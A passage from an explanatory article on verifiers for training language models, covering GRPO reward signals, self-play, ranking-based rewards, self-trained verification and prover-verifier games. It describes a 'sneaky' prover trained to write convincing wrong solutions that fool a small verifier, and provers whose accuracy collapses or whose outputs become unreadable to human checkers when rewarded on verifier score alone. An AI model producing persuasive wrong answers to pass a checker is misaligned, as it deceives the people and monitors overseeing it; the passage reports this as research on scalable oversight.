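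A lenient verifier makes this common. In the earlier example with a strong generator, the verifier accepted 95% of answers. If its verdicts were independent, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers would get only Yes verdicts. The share would be higher if answers to the same question tended to get the same verdict.

Nearly equal scores cause a different problem. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If seven answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.98, GRPO penalises the 0.98 answer exactly as much as if it had scored 0. Probabilities of "Yes" bunch near 0 and 1 after a written critique, so much of the training signal could come from meaningless differences.

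The signal is strongest when the generator succeeds about half the time. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a model without a verifier for the problem at hand. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter model writes practice problems related to a hard programming problem, and another copy tries to solve them. The first copy gets the highest reward when the second succeeds in half of its attempts. The rewards come from running the code. The method beat sampling and filtering at every verifier strength tested, and its lead grew as the verifier got weaker. It failed when the model almost never solved the original problem before training. When no good verifier exists, this kind of practice may be a better use of compute than sampling more answers.

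### Building rewards from rankings

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that generative reward models were clearly better than discriminative ones at ranking responses, but hardly better as a source of training rewards. They blame the conversion of a comparison into a probability, because the probability tends to collapse after reasoning and partly reflects the model's confidence instead of the response's quality.

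Their remedy is to ask the reward model only which of two responses is better, then count wins. For a group of m responses, the reward for response i is:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\text{response } i \text{ beats response } j]$$

Here α is a scaling factor. If eight responses form a clean ranking, each wins a different number of comparisons, from zero to seven, so no two get the same reward. When the comparisons are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method repeats each comparison and drops the least consistent results until a ranking remains.

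A second version compares each response with a few fixed *anchor* responses, which a separate copy of the model wrote. For 16 responses and four anchors, this takes 64 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. However, responses can tie again if they all beat every anchor.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator trained with reward models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers the generator's responses to those of a reference model. MATH-500 scores answers against a key.

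| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3-billion reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8-billion | MATH-500, 3-billion | MATH-500, 8-billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 27.4% | 27.4% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Discriminative score | 30.5% | 33.2% | 42.6% | 42.0% |
| Probability of being preferred | 31.4% | 35.8% | 44.8% | 41.2% |
| Wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% | 45.6% | 46.4% |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes each | 37.5% | 41.3% | 48.4% | 48.6% |

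A 3-billion-parameter reward model that only ranked responses trained the generator better than an 8-billion-parameter one that supplied probabilities. This is good evidence for a small verifier, since the 3-billion-parameter model was less than half the generator's size and the MATH-500 gains don't depend on another model's judgement. The setup in the last row also used eight times as many judgements per comparison.

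Rankings suit open-ended responses, which nearly always differ in quality. They are riskier for questions with one right answer. If all eight answers are wrong, a ranking still rewards the most convincing one, whereas eight No verdicts would leave the generator unchanged. If all eight are correct, the ranking rewards differences in style.

### Self-Trained Verification

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses the verifier in a loop. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier gives a verdict and written feedback. If the verifier rejects the solution, the generator revises it. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or after 20 rounds. With an untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated, much as happens when the pool of sampled answers is too large.

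Their training method, STV, starts from the same idea as GenRM, that a model can find an error more easily when it sees a reference solution. The teacher and the student begin as the same model, but only the teacher's prompt contains the reference. In GenRM, the student imitates critiques that the teacher has written. In STV, the student writes its own critique, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. A second term rewards correct verdicts:

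$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STV}} = D\bigl(V(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

V(· | x, y) is the student's distribution over critiques of solution y to question x, y* is the reference, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. Plain imitation of the teacher's critiques brought no gain in this setting. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a student trained only on the teacher's text cannot continue well once its own critique departs from that text.

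The tests used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, with that model as both generator and verifier. On the easier half, the loop solved 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with STV. On the other half, which the model had failed in all 32 trial attempts, the loop solved 5.5% with STV. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only a little. On the hardest science questions, accuracy rose from 2.1% with an untrained verifier to 21.0% with STV.

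With STV, the 8-billion-parameter generator also did better than single answers from Qwen3-32B, which solved 17.8% of the easier mathematics group. That comparison favours STV, because up to 20 rounds of checking and rewriting can take more computation than one answer from a model four times the size.

The test of smaller verifiers used the same 8-billion-parameter generator. Before training, verifiers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did no better than the generator checking its own answers. After training, the 4-billion-parameter verifier reached 26.4%, only one point below the trained 8-billion-parameter one. The 1.7-billion-parameter verifier reached 21.7%, about level with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, so shrinking the verifier this far lost most of the benefit of training.

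Part of the gain comes from feedback, which a reranker can't use. When the researchers replaced every verdict with the correct one, STV's feedback still added 3.2 points over untrained feedback on the easier group. But when the verifiers instead chose among independent samples, with the same amount of computation as the loop, the STV verifier chose better than the untrained one for all three generators tested. The training should therefore help in ordinary reranking too.

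Finally, they trained the generator inside the loop. The generator received the verifier's feedback as input, but its reward depended only on whether the final solution was correct. This requires an answer key, but it protects the training from the verifier's errors, because a wrong answer gets no reward even if the verifier accepts it.

The generator had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Training it in the loop raised its accuracy on first attempts, with no verifier present, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier group and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. Most of this gain didn't depend on the trained verifier. Across both groups, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator checked its own work during training, and to 31.2% with STV. The trained verifier made a larger difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 39.4% with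 self-checking and 43.3% with STV.

### Training large models to be checkable

The other way to help a small verifier is to change the solutions it reads. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller one could judge correctly, then tested whether people could judge them too. This is directly relevant to scalable oversight, where the weaker supervisor may eventually be a person.

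Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the larger one, the *prover*, had used about 1,000 times as much computation in its initial training. The verifier gave a score without writing any reasoning. The problems were school mathematics with known answers, and training alternated between two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
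2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the *helpful* role it earned rewards for correct solutions with high scores, and in the *sneaky* role for incorrect solutions with high scores.

The sneaky solutions became training data for the next verifier, which was then more likely to catch errors the previous one had missed. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The verifier also got better at the skill a reranker needs, picking correct solutions from pools in which half were wrong.

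For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the starting model's, but its accuracy rose only half as much, to about 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a *legibility tax*.

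Training worked similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers caution that better settings might have prevented either problem.

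They also tried rewarding the prover for its score alone, without checking correctness. In early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually collapsed. This generally took longer as the verifier improved, and after enough rounds, training with some verifiers finished without a collapse. But people found the solutions no easier to judge, so the benefit to people seems to depend on combining the score with known answers. The evidence comes from a single set of fairly easy problems and from judges working under time pressure. The researchers also acknowledge design flaws in some of the human tests, though not in the main one on helpful solutions.

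Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, the *translator*, rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. Training penalises the translator for making a wrong answer look convincing. With 7-billion-parameter solvers and translators and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the system scored 56.9% on school mathematics, against 57.0% for the solver alone. Their version of the original game scored 22.3%, but they note that its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap.

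The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They also did not measure whether the verifier could choose better from a pool of translated solutions, which would be the natural next test for reranking. Using an even smaller verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, led to little visible improvement in the writing.
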